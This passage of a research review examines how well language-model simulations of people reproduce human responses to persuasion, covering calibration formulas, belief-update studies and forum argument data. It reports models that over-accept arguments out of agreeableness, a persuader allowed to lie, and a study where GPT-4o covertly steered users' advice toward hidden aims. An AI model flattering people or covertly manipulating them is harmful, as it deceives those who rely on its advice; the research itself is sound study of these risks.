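Predicting which individuals will get vaccinated doesn't solve this either. The Swedish questionnaire had four items on attitudes to vaccines, and with them the pilot-trained models' individual predictions had 15 to 17% less squared error than predicting the group's rate for everyone. Someone who trusts vaccines is likelier to get one with or without a payment, so a model can rank people well even if it misestimates the payment's effect. According to Batistoni and colleagues, a 5-point treatment effect changes the average squared error by only about 0.002, so training a model to predict outcomes barely penalizes it for getting the effect wrong.

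A pilot provides some evidence about the effect, but here the noise was about as large as the effect. The participants' profiles provide no evidence about it because they describe people before the treatment. A model would have to fill the gap with what it learned in training about money and persuasion, and the released models' estimates suggest that they had not learned enough.

Comparing these simulations with the successful forecasts doesn't show that models can forecast experiments but can't simulate them, because the two differ in several other ways. The forecasts came from newer and much stronger models, which gave an effect size directly and covered many kinds of study. Batistoni and colleagues had older or smaller models play individuals in two trials on a single subject. The Swedish trial would also be hard for any forecaster, since four of its five effects were about 2 points or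 less. A fair comparison would have the same current model both forecast and simulate the same new trials.

### How human data can correct simulated data

A popular method of statistical calibration, which corrects simulated data with human data, is prediction-powered inference. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the estimator for an average in this form:

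estimate = λ × (average prediction for N unlabelled people) + average of (outcome − λ × prediction) for n labelled people

The number λ (lambda) is the weight given to the predictions. In the sugar-tax study, suppose 200 people rate the tax at 50 on average. The model predicts an average of 58 for those 200 people and 60 for another 600 who weren't surveyed. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + (50 − 58) = 52. With λ = 0.5, both predictions are halved, so the estimate is 30 + (50 − 29) = 51. With λ = 0, the predictions have no effect, and the estimate is the human average of 50.

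The model overstates support by 8 points among the 200 labelled people, so the first calculation subtracts 8 points from its average prediction for the 600 unlabelled people. Equivalently, the model predicts that the 600 are 2 points more favourable than the 200, which suggests that the recruited sample was slightly unfavourable. The estimate is therefore 2 points above that sample's measured average. If the model had overstated everyone's support by another 20 points, both average predictions would have risen by 20 and the estimate would not have changed. The correction works only if both groups come from the same population and the model's predictions don't depend on which group a person is in.

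Correcting the bias doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's outcomes, s that of the predictions, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the two. The variance of the estimate is then:

σ²/n − 2λρσs/n + λ²s²(1/n + 1/N)

The first term is the variance from using the labelled people alone. The second is the benefit of informative predictions, and the third is the noise that the predictions add. The total is smallest when λ = ρ(σ/s) × N/(N + n), which gives:

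(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

The gain in precision depends only on the correlation and the two sample sizes. With three unlabelled people for every labelled one (N = 3n) and a correlation of 0.4, the bracket is 1 − 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.88. Since 1/0.88 is about 1.14, the estimate is as precise as one from about 14% more labelled people. Doubling the effective sample at the same ratio would require the bracket to fall to 0.5, which takes a correlation of about 0.82. The table gives the gain for other correlations.

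| Correlation between prediction and outcome | Gain in effective sample, N = 3n | Gain with unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 178% |

Because the correlation is squared, weak predictions add very little to the effective sample size, however many a researcher generates. The digital twins described earlier correlated with their human counterparts at 0.20 on average, so even a million of them would increase it by no more than about 4%.

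The choice of λ also affects the variance. If the predictions vary as much as the outcomes and the correlation between them is 0.4, the best λ in the example is 0.3. Setting λ to 1 would make the variance 53% larger than ignoring the model. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 predictions in two survey experiments on default options. Full correction, with λ set to 1, increased the variance by 36% in an experiment on organ donation and by 8% in one on green energy. Arbour and colleagues recommend an ordinary regression that includes the prediction as one more variable, because its weight falls towards zero when the prediction is uninformative. This method reduced the variance by about 2% in the organ donation experiment and 14% in the green energy one.

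### From averages to treatment effects

To estimate a treatment effect, a researcher can apply the correction in each arm and subtract one result from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) develops a family of such estimators, which treat predictions as an extra measurement within a randomised experiment, not as a substitute for its participants. Some use a different λ in each arm, which helps when the model predicts one arm better than the other. Others use the model's predictions for each unlabelled person under both conditions. A person's general attitude affects both predictions, so subtracting one from the other removes much of its influence and makes the estimated effect less variable.

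*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) also presents software that divides a budget between human responses and model predictions. In its example, the budget is $5,000, each human response costs $5, and each prediction costs one cent. Instead of 1,000 people, the software recommends 970 people plus predictions for another 7,500, which gives a result as precise as one from about 1,900 people. However, the example uses invented data, in which the correlation between prediction and outcome is about 0.77 in one arm and 0.64 in the other. If the correlation were 0.4, the formula for estimating an average suggests that the same mix would be only as precise as a sample of about 1,130 people.

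A model's predictions can make a human estimate of a treatment effect more precise only if they correlate with human outcomes within each arm. Predictions and outcomes can both be higher in the treatment arm even if the model cannot predict who in that arm will score above the average. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with digital twins in 12 behavioural experiments. In an experiment on framing, the twins produced an effect of 0.94 SD, fairly close to the human effect of 0.76, but the correlation within the arms was only 0.003, so the twins could add almost no precision to a human study. In another experiment, the twins got the direction of the effect wrong, although the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12.

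The median correlation was 0.028. Wang and colleagues tested whether the twins could stand in for the missing 10% of participants when a study had recruited only 90% of its target. The twins never could, in 500 repetitions for each experiment at its actual size. These twins used GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers tried six models on a study of how Democrats and Republicans view each other, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.22. Even with a λ estimated from the full human sample, no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%.

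### What the correction gained in the vaccination trials

The Swedish trial had three held-out participants for every labelled one, the same ratio as in the worked example. Batistoni and colleagues treated the held-out outcomes as unknown and used a version of the correction suited to their regressions. The pilot-trained models increased the effective sample by 6 to 15%, depending on the model and treatment. A 15% increase is equivalent to about 250 extra participants. The formula predicted the gains almost exactly, with ρ measured after adjusting for the other variables in the regression.

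GPT-4o gained 6 to 11% with no training on the trial. Its predicted vaccination rates were clearly wrong, but it ranked people fairly well, and the correction removed the error in the overall level. The models trained on related studies and then on the pilot predicted realistic vaccination rates but gained at most 3%.

Most of the gain depended on using the model's probabilities. When the researchers replaced each probability with a random "yes" or "no" drawn from it, so that each simulated participant gave one definite answer as a real one does, the pilot-trained models' average gain fell from 10% to 2%. The draw discards much of the information in the probabilities, because a person with an 80% chance of "yes" and another with a 60% chance will often both come out as "yes".

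A simple statistical model did nearly as well as the best language model. Batistoni and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to the four attitude items and the treatment groups in the pilot. It increased the effective sample size by 9 to 15%, within 3 percentage points of the best language model's increase for every treatment. The useful information was in the questionnaire, and the language models had no clear advantage in extracting it. Similarly, in two survey experiments by Arbour and colleagues, a simple regression on ten questionnaire measures matched or beat GPT-5.4's predictions.

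In Ghana the researchers could not distinguish any gain from zero. Vaccination varied mainly between villages, and the profiles didn't indicate which villages would vaccinate. Spreading the labelled participants across more villages would have helped far more. They came from 45 whole villages, and drawing the same number from 134 of the 182 available villages would have cut the standard error, the typical error due to chance, by about 39%, as much as labelling 2.7 times as many people in whole villages.

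Language models may help more when the useful information is in text that an ordinary regression can't use. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) re-analysed an experiment on whether free access increases citations of scientific papers. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of abstracts on qualities such as writing and likely impact. For papers in the journal *Science*, adding these comparisons to the analysis improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. The model might have learned the papers' later reputations in training, although it rarely picked *Science* when asked where to submit them. In two studies with only conventional data, the gain was 3% for an algebra course and undetectable for reoffending. Persuasion studies produce plenty of text, so their gains could be closer to those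 in the citation experiment, but only text from before the treatment can safely be used this way.

### Whether past agreement justifies substitution

All these corrections need human outcomes from the study itself. Many researchers would rather show that a model matched people in earlier studies and then use it alone in a new one. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't support firm conclusions about people, however closely the model matched them before.

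They argue that leakage can make a model's accuracy on past studies overstate how well it will do on a new one. They also argue that its errors may differ between the groups being compared, a problem that applies even without leakage. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression using those labels gave an estimate off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 95%.

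For example, a researcher who validated the pilot-trained vaccination models on vaccination rates would have approved them and then reported effects copied from the pilot.

The best reply is that a well-designed validation can provide evidence about new cases. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton, in which the researcher defines all the scenarios in advance and tests a random sample of them on people. Suppose there are 200 possible versions of the sugar-tax article, which vary in length, source and argument. The researcher tests a random 40 on people and compares the simulated effects with the real ones. If the typical error is 2 points, that is a fair estimate of the typical error on the other 160. Leakage doesn't undermine this, because versions in the model's training data are as likely to be selected for testing as any others.

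This answers the first objection well. It can also partly answer the second, provided the researcher measures errors in treatment effects and not in individual answers. A researcher who needs only a rough answer could reasonably rely on the simulation for the remaining versions. But a typical error is an average, and the simulation could still be badly wrong about the article that matters most. The guarantee also covers only the defined set. Forty experiments on newspaper articles are not reliable evidence about a conversation with a chatbot, and nobody can draw a random sample that includes experiments too harmful to run.

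Calibration has a similar limit, since a correction learned from one group may be wrong for another. Wang and colleagues tried applying a correction from one survey sample to another, but they could not tell whether it was right without human answers from the second sample. Hullman and colleagues warn that by the time a researcher has enough human data to estimate the model's bias reliably, those data may be sufficient on their own.

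Researchers could use calibration in a study of manipulation or fraud if they could safely expose a modest number of people to the treatment. If they can't expose anyone, they have no human data from which to calculate a correction. They could measure the model's error in a milder experiment and assume it is the same in the harmful one, but that assumption would be hardest to check in the cases where they needed it.

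## How people and simulated participants change their minds after reading arguments

Short written arguments are safe enough to show to people, so researchers can collect the human data needed to test simulated persuasion. Two studies from 2026 compared how people and models responded to the same arguments. One measured people's opinions before and after they read comments, and the other used an online forum where people say when a reply has changed their mind.

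### A simulated counterpart for every reader

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 430 people in the UK and analysed the answers of the 391 who finished on time. Each person considered three topics: whether everyone should receive a universal basic income, whether penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and whether drugs like Ozempic are a good way to lose weight. For each topic, they rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. A random draw decided whether the comments leaned towards the idea, against it or neither way.

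The researchers then simulated each person separately with six models. Each model received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting opinion, along with the same three comments, and predicted the person's final rating. This paired design let the researchers measure the error for each of the 1,173 opinion changes (391 people times three topics) as well as the error in the average.

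| Model | Average difference (people minus simulation) | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. The other five showed no clear bias, but their individual errors were large for a five-point scale. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest individual error, because its overestimates of some people's final ratings roughly cancelled out its underestimates of others'. Newer and larger models weren't always better, although within a model family the larger ones usually had smaller individual errors.

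### The same average from different movements

As in the sugar-tax example, a simulation can get the average right while misrepresenting how people respond. Suppose ten people all start at 1 ("agree") and read comments arguing against their view.

| Group | Change in rating, person by person | Average change | Number who didn't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3 | −0.6 | 7 |
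| Simulated counterparts | −1, 0, −1, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −1, 0 | −0.6 | 4 |

The average change in opinion is the same for the real and simulated participants, but most of the people ignored the comments and one swung from "agree" to "strongly disagree". The simulation instead shows small changes in many participants and misses that one large change. Its average individual error is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for a forecast that nobody would move, even though that forecast gets the overall effect wrong. A low individual error is therefore impressive only if it is lower than the error from predicting no change.

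Pohl and colleagues found much the same pattern. People kept their starting opinion more often than the simulated participants did, and when people did change their opinion, they tended to change it more. The models also gave neutral final ratings more often than people did and, with a few exceptions, extreme ratings less often. For all six models, the distribution of final ratings differed significantly from the human one.

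The third distortion concerned which comments people found convincing. The researchers correlated each person's ranking of the three comments with the simulated ranking. The average correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and about 0 no relation. But people disagreed a good deal with one another about the comments, so another person's ranking might not have matched much better. A clearer failure was that each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever persona it was given. A simulation like this would overstate how widely people agree on which message is best.

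Some models also reacted to wording that had no clear effect on how people changed their minds. Half of the participants saw a statement in favour of a basic income and half saw one against it. Support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points in the first group and 0.36 in the second. Among Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants, it fell by 0.54 and 0.05 points respectively. When Pohl and colleagues split the results by topic and by set of comments, they found more errors that had cancelled out in the overall average.

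### Why "no significant difference" doesn't establish a match

A difference can fail to reach significance because the model is accurate, or because the study is too small to detect its bias. With 100 opinion changes instead of 1,173, even Llama would probably have passed. Correcting for testing six models also makes it easier to pass, because it lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. GPT-5.2, with a p-value of 0.017, would have failed without the correction. Such corrections guard against false alarms, but a missed bias is the more serious mistake for someone who hopes to use a model in place of people.

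To show that a model matches people, a researcher has to decide in advance how much bias is tolerable, then show that the true bias is very likely smaller. Pohl and colleagues set no such limit. The reported p-values imply that each average difference is uncertain by about 0.06 or 0.07 points either way, which puts GPT-5-Mini's bias between about −0.06 and 0.08. If the limit were 0.1 points, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3 Flash would qualify, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B would not, because their biases could be as large as 0.12.

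GPT-5-Mini would therefore pass an equivalence test on the average, even though its errors for individuals were larger than those of any other model except Llama. Passing such a test can justify using a model to estimate average effects on these topics, but not to find out who is susceptible.

### The need for real starting opinions

The models' fairly good averages depended on being given each person's starting opinion, which simulations often lack. In a further test, Pohl and colleagues withheld this opinion, so the model had to invent one from the persona and the person's familiarity with the topic. All six models produced the wrong distribution of starting opinions, with too few strong views. After the simulated participants read the comments and updated these opinions, their final ratings differed significantly from people's for every model.

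Personas didn't make up for the missing opinions. Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts of three models, but kept the real starting opinion. This sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. With GPT-5-Mini, for example, the average difference was 0.011 with the full persona and −0.005 without either kind of detail. The personas probably helped little because these traits barely predicted how people changed their minds. However, agreeableness, a personality trait, predicted the simulated opinion changes of Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, but not those of people.

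Personas may be more useful for predicting people's initial beliefs. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) had nine small open-weight models predict which side 5,775 users of a debating website would take. Without any information about the user, the models averaged 50.5 out of 100, near chance. Demographic details raised the score by about 6 points, the user's earlier opinions by about 6.5, and both together by about 8. Demographics helped most with politics and religion, while earlier opinions helped more with subjects such as sport and entertainment. Pohl and colleagues deliberately avoided topics closely tied to people's identity, so their personas might have done better on a topic such as abortion than on penalty shootouts. Still, the best model that Malone and colleagues tested scored only 63.5 when given both kinds of information.

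In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar paired test with 341 people and 12 open-weight models. Participants rated a true or false statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw how others had rated it, and could then change their answer. The models had to generate the simulated participants' starting beliefs, which correlated with the real ones at 0.31 at best. The simulated participants also changed their beliefs more than people did, and in 11 of the 12 models they conformed more closely to the views of others. Participants saw other people's ratings but not their arguments, so a stronger response to arguments can't explain the larger changes.

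These failures matter most in simulations of social media, where artificial users exchange messages over many rounds. Even if the first round starts from real opinions, each later round starts from the models' output in the previous one. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "simulation drift". They infer it from single-round tests, so how quickly it builds up is unknown.

### Why simulated opinions crowd together

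Simulated opinions also vary too little outside persuasion experiments, even with recent models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents answering 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the answers varied less than people's.

A model's answers can vary less than people's because it makes the best possible guess about each person. The variance of people's answers is the variance between the averages of different kinds of people plus the variance among people of the same kind. Suppose the details in a persona account for a quarter of the total. A model that gives every persona the average answer for that kind of person will minimize its squared error, but its answers will have only a quarter of the real variance. To reproduce the rest, it would have to answer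 like a randomly chosen person of that kind, which would make its errors about individuals larger.

Other prediction methods also produce answers that vary less than people's. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a test on Mandarin-language surveys, language models had a variance ratio of 0.84 to 0.85, where 1 would match people. A random forest, a standard statistical method for making predictions, had a lower ratio of 0.72.

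Simulated answers can also match the total spread of human answers while varying too little at any one time. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes a simulated panel of corporate finance chiefs who rated their optimism from 0 to 100. Over the whole period, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 16.2, close to the human 17.6, but within a single quarter it averaged 12.3, compared with 16.5 among people. The simulated executives' average optimism changed more from quarter to quarter than people's did, which made up most of the difference. The same error could go unnoticed in a persuasion study if simulated participants all reacted together to each new message.

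Correcting the spread of answers to each question would still not produce realistic people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compared whole sets of answers to see whether the simulated sample contained respondents like the real ones. In the main tests, every language model did worse than a method that drew each answer separately from the human totals, without trying to make one person's answers fit together. In studies of belief change, a simulated person may therefore start with a combination of opinions that few real people hold, and the argument is then tested on that combination.

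### Replies that changed someone's mind

The second comparison used opinion changes that people had reported outside any experiment. On the forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" and explains why. For *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. Posters had to accept that they might be wrong, yet in about 70% of the busier discussions nobody changed the poster's mind.

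Lin Chen, Yitong Chen and Yong Li took 3,016 pairs of replies from this collection for *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026). Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had won a delta. The researchers had eight models judge each reply separately, telling each model that it had written the post and asking whether the reply had changed its view.

To measure agreement with the real posters, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

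κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Half of the replies had won a delta, so a model that guessed without reading them would agree with the poster about half the time, however often it said yes. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, agreed with the poster on 58.9% of replies, so its kappa was (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest kappa, 0.079, and agreed with the poster on about 54% of replies.

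These scores are poor, but people do no better at guessing a stranger's reaction. Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, asked crowd workers to read 200 discussions from the same forum and judge whether each reply would convince the poster. The majority verdict was right 57% of the time, in the middle of the range for the eight models. Their task differed slightly because the workers saw both replies together and could read the challenger's later messages. Still, the low kappas are weak evidence that models respond less like the poster than another person would. Some of the difficulty must come from the task itself, although a neural network that Hidey and McKeown trained on thousands of the forum's discussions reached 63%.

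### Over-accepting and over-resisting models

The models differed much more in how often they were persuaded than in how often they were right. The next table gives errors as a percentage of all judgements. The last column is calculated from the two error rates and would be 50% for the real posters.

| Model and role | Rejected a winning reply | Accepted a losing reply | All replies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
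| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 30.9% | 13.4% | about 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, as the poster | 21.7% | 21.8% | about 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the poster | 8.0% | 37.6% | about 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 38.2% | 8.6% | about 20% |

GLM-4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made almost the same number of errors when playing the poster. But a researcher who used them as targets in a persuasion study would conclude that the arguments worked a third of the time with one model and four fifths of the time with the other. GPT-5.5 also accepted arguments too often. MiniMax got the overall rate right, but it gave the same answer in all three repeated runs for only 58.5% of replies, so its overall rate was partly due to chance.

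In the last row, the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. All eight accepted fewer replies, and Gemini's rate fell from about 80% to about 20%. Lin Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster accepts more replies because chatbots tend to agree with whoever is addressing them. People, by contrast, usually think others are easier to persuade than they are themselves.

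But the observers' scepticism may be reasonable, because the models weren't told that half of the replies had succeeded. In the training sample that Hidey and McKeown drew from the forum, only about 24% of replies had succeeded, even though every post had at least one successful reply. An observer that accepts 20% of replies is close to that rate. Earlier tests on field experiments also found that a model's accuracy could depend on whether it was asked to observe or take part, but here the choice of role could determine whether a study reports that most arguments work or that most fail.

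### Which features persuade people and models

Lin Chen and colleagues also looked at which features of a reply predicted success. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Confident language helped slightly with people and made no clear difference with models. The odds of persuading a person rose by about 15% for a given increase in wording that was not in the original post, while the odds of persuading a model fell by about 9%. Tan and colleagues had already found that, of the features they studied, new wording best predicted whether a reply would persuade people. A researcher who used models to choose among draft messages might therefore discard the ones that offer people a new way of looking at the issue.

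The models also seemed less responsive than people to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded posters 42% of the time and models 24% of the time on average. Only about 1% of the replies (roughly 60) were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Replies that combined logic and emotion with an appeal to experience or authority, about 15% of the total, persuaded models more often than people (66% against 57%). Asking the models to act as observers instead of playing the poster brought most of their responses to wording and style closer to people's.

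The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55. As with ratings of social norms, the models in a panel would make many of the same mistakes.

### Whether moral claims are harder

Lin Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort the posts into claims of fact (28%), value (45%) and policy (27%). Agreement with the posters was about the same for all three, whether the model played the poster or observed. If moral subjects were the main source of models' errors, as one explanation of the field-experiment results suggests, agreement should have been lower for claims of value.

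This is only modest evidence against a general weakness on moral questions. Overall agreement was so low that there was little room for it to be lower on one kind of claim. The categories were also hard to apply. When two of the researchers sorted 100 posts by hand, their kappa was only 0.45, and misclassified posts would make any real difference harder to detect. The "value" category covers any judgement of merit or importance, so it is much broader than the ethical dilemmas in the field experiments.

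### What a delta can't reveal

Posters award deltas publicly and voluntarily, so one who changes their mind without awarding a delta counts as unpersuaded. So does one who is persuaded only after several more messages. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) point out in *Change My View?* that deltas almost certainly miss smaller shifts. Deltas also don't distinguish a complete reversal from a minor concession. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be correct judgements about posters who didn't say they had been persuaded.

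Timing also affects the outcome. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The models saw one reply at a time, without knowing when it had arrived or what the poster had already read, so they would have made mistakes even if they had judged every argument perfectly.

Because the collection is public and about a decade old, the discussions and their deltas may be in the models' training data. Such leakage should raise agreement, so it can't explain the low scores, and the models' true ability may be even lower. Pohl and colleagues' study is less exposed to this problem because its participants' ratings were new, but the comments came from the same forum. They acknowledge that where they found no significant difference, the models may have benefited from having seen how other readers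 reacted.

The largest limitation of the forum data for persuasion research is that only the poster, who volunteered to be argued with, judges each reply. If a model accepts a reply that the poster rejected, the data can't show whether most people with the same opinion would have accepted it too. Pohl and colleagues had about 130 people read each set of comments, enough to estimate the average response and how much individuals varied.

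## How people and simulated targets respond in persuasive conversations

In a conversation, a persuader can make several attempts and build each message on the target's last reply. A simulated target has to respond believably at every turn, because one odd answer changes what the persuader tries next. Most studies measure people's beliefs only before and after the conversation, so they can't show which messages had an effect. Moore and colleagues built a website that records people's beliefs after every message, and used the records to test simulated targets.

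### Beliefs recorded after every message

Each participant rated their agreement with a statement, such as "social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued for the statement if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. In the standard version, it sent four messages of at most 300 characters, and the participant gave a new rating after each one. Its instructions allowed it to lie. The researchers counted movement towards GPT-5's side as positive, whether the rating rose or fell.

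The study covered 255 conversations, one per person. GPT-5 changed people's beliefs more than a control conversation on an unrelated topic did. This held whether people typed or spoke, and also when they discussed a decision from their own lives, such as leaving a job. The control group had only nine people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In the standard group of 32 people, GPT-5 was less persuasive when it did more to build up its own credibility. The same was true in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. By contrast, Lin Chen and colleagues found that models judging forum replies gave credibility more weight than people did. A persuader that claims expertise might therefore do better with simulated targets than with people, although both findings are only correlations.

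### Two groups or one wide spread

The finding about two groups comes from 84 people who discussed the statement about social media. A clustering algorithm sorted them by how their beliefs changed over the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 1, beliefs moved by an average of 0.039 in the group of 44 people and 0.437 in the group of 40. In the group of 40, most of the change came early, and beliefs then moved part of the way back.

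The average change across all 84 people was 0.23. A simulator in which everyone moved by 0.23 would match that average but be inaccurate for almost everyone. It would overstate the change by about 0.19 for a typical person in the first group and understate it by about 0.21 for a typical person in the second. Simulated reactions to written arguments also varied too little, but in a conversation a simulator could get the timing of the change wrong too.

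Moore and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests. They requested two, so the two groups don't prove that there are two types of person. Given the heights of a thousand women, the same method would return a short group and a tall group, even though most of the women are close to average height.

A single wide spread of responses could have produced nearly the same result. If belief changes followed one bell curve with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.25, splitting it in the middle would give halves averaging 0.03 and 0.43, almost exactly the reported figures. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall, and that finer distinctions will need more data. The uniform simulator would still be wrong about most people, because only about one in six would fall within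 0.05 of the curve's average.

Each participant also had only one conversation, so someone who held firm on the topic of social media might be persuaded on another. People who agreed more strongly with the statement at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot, probably in part because their agreement could fall further. Someone who starts at 55 can fall by at most 55 points, compared with 95 for someone who starts at 95.

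### A target made of linked beliefs

Moore and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated target. The ordinary target was a language model that played a person with a given starting belief and reported its belief after each message. The second also had a map of related beliefs in its prompt. The third, the structured target, stored its beliefs outside the language model in a Bayesian network, a set of statements whose probabilities are linked so that a change in one affects the others. For example, the statement about social media might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce people's attention spans.

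To build each network, one language model proposed four related beliefs and another estimated how likely each combination of them was. The researchers gave each structured target a starting belief and made it susceptible to logic, emotion or authority. Every message from the persuader then went through three steps:

1. Split the message into claims. A language model picks out each separate claim and notes which belief it bears on, how strongly it favours the persuader's side, and how far it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
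2. Update the network. A formula turns each claim into a small push on the relevant belief, and the change spreads through the links.
3. Write the reply. A language model receives the updated beliefs and the conversation so far, and writes what the target says next.

When a claim favours the persuader's side, the formula multiplies the odds of the relevant belief by 1 + f × u. Here u = 2 × (p − 0.5), where p is the claim's support for the persuader's side on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor f is larger when the claim is more relevant to the belief and when its style of argument suits the target.

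Suppose the target assigns a 50% probability to the claim that short videos reduce attention spans, and the persuader cites a study with p = 0.9 and f = 0.5. Then u is 0.8 and the odds are multiplied by 1.4, which raises the probability to 58%. Suppose also that the target would put the main statement at 70% if short videos reduce attention spans and at 30% if they don't. Its belief in the main statement then rises from 50% to 53%. A single claim usually changes little, though several good ones can add up.

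### How the simulated targets compared

The table gives the results of five tests. Lower figures are better for the gap in the first row and the error in the last row.

| Test | Ordinary target | Ordinary target with belief map | Structured target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between arguing for and against a claim | 0.154 | 0.236 | 0.077 |
| Movement under bare repetition, minus movement under GPT-5 | +0.076 | +0.098 | −0.069 |
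| Rank of bare repetition among six persuaders | 2nd | 1st | 6th |
| Human-likeness score (people scored 80.0) | 64.7 | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| Error in reproducing people's outcomes | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1429 |

For the first test, Moore and colleagues ran matched pairs of conversations on 27 statements. In one conversation, the target began by rejecting the statement and GPT-5 argued for it. In the other, the target began equally sure that the statement was true and GPT-5 argued against it. In one pair, the target with the belief map moved by 0.92 towards restoring felons' right to vote but did not move at all in the other direction. A researcher who relied on that target would conclude that campaigning for the reform works and campaigning against it does not. However, real people may also be easier to move in one direction on some subjects. The researchers had no human data for this test, so the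 target with the smallest gap between the two directions isn't necessarily the most realistic.

The next test used a persuader that offered no arguments. It just repeated one sentence at every turn, saying that the statement was true or that it was false. Both ordinary targets changed their beliefs more in response to this than to GPT-5. In a debate about internet censorship, repetition raised an ordinary target's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03. This may be partly because chatbots tend to agree, and because a flat assertion contains no weak argument to object to.

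Moore and colleagues then ranked bare repetition against five recent language models from different companies. Bare repetition beat four of the five models on the ordinary target and all five on the target with the belief map, but came last on the structured target. The choice of target also affected results for the language models, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less persuasive on the structured target than on the other two. A company that used such a ranking to decide which of its models needed stronger safeguards could pick the wrong one.

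The repetition test included no human participants. People might change their views slightly when a chatbot repeats itself, but they would be unlikely to find repetition more persuasive than an argument. The structured target's resistance is also weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the researchers largely built it in. The target's formula bases a claim's force on its use of logic, emotion or authority, so a bare assertion, which uses little of any of them, has little force.

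The human-likeness score is GPT-5.4's rating of how human the target seemed, based on 50 conversations of each kind and the belief ratings. The structured target scored about as well as real people. The belief map alone did not raise the score, which suggests that the step-by-step updating raised it. But a language model's rating of how human a target seems is weak evidence about how people change their minds.

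The last test is more informative because it compares the simulated targets with real people. The 84 people in the social media conversations had also rated the linked beliefs, so Moore and colleagues could start each simulated target with a real person's beliefs and compare the outcomes. The structured target's error was less than 2% lower than the ordinary target's. The researchers call this a pilot result, and it covers only one statement.

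Predicting the outcome from another real person with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.1507, higher than for any of the simulators. A second person has their own unusual reactions, so this test, too, can favour simulators that vary too little. The simulators' lower errors therefore don't show that they were more human than people.

### Predicting the effect of covertly steered advice

Moore and colleagues told participants in advance that the conversation would be persuasive. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has less reason to be on guard. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a hidden aim in four of the six versions of the experiment, harmful in two and beneficial in two.

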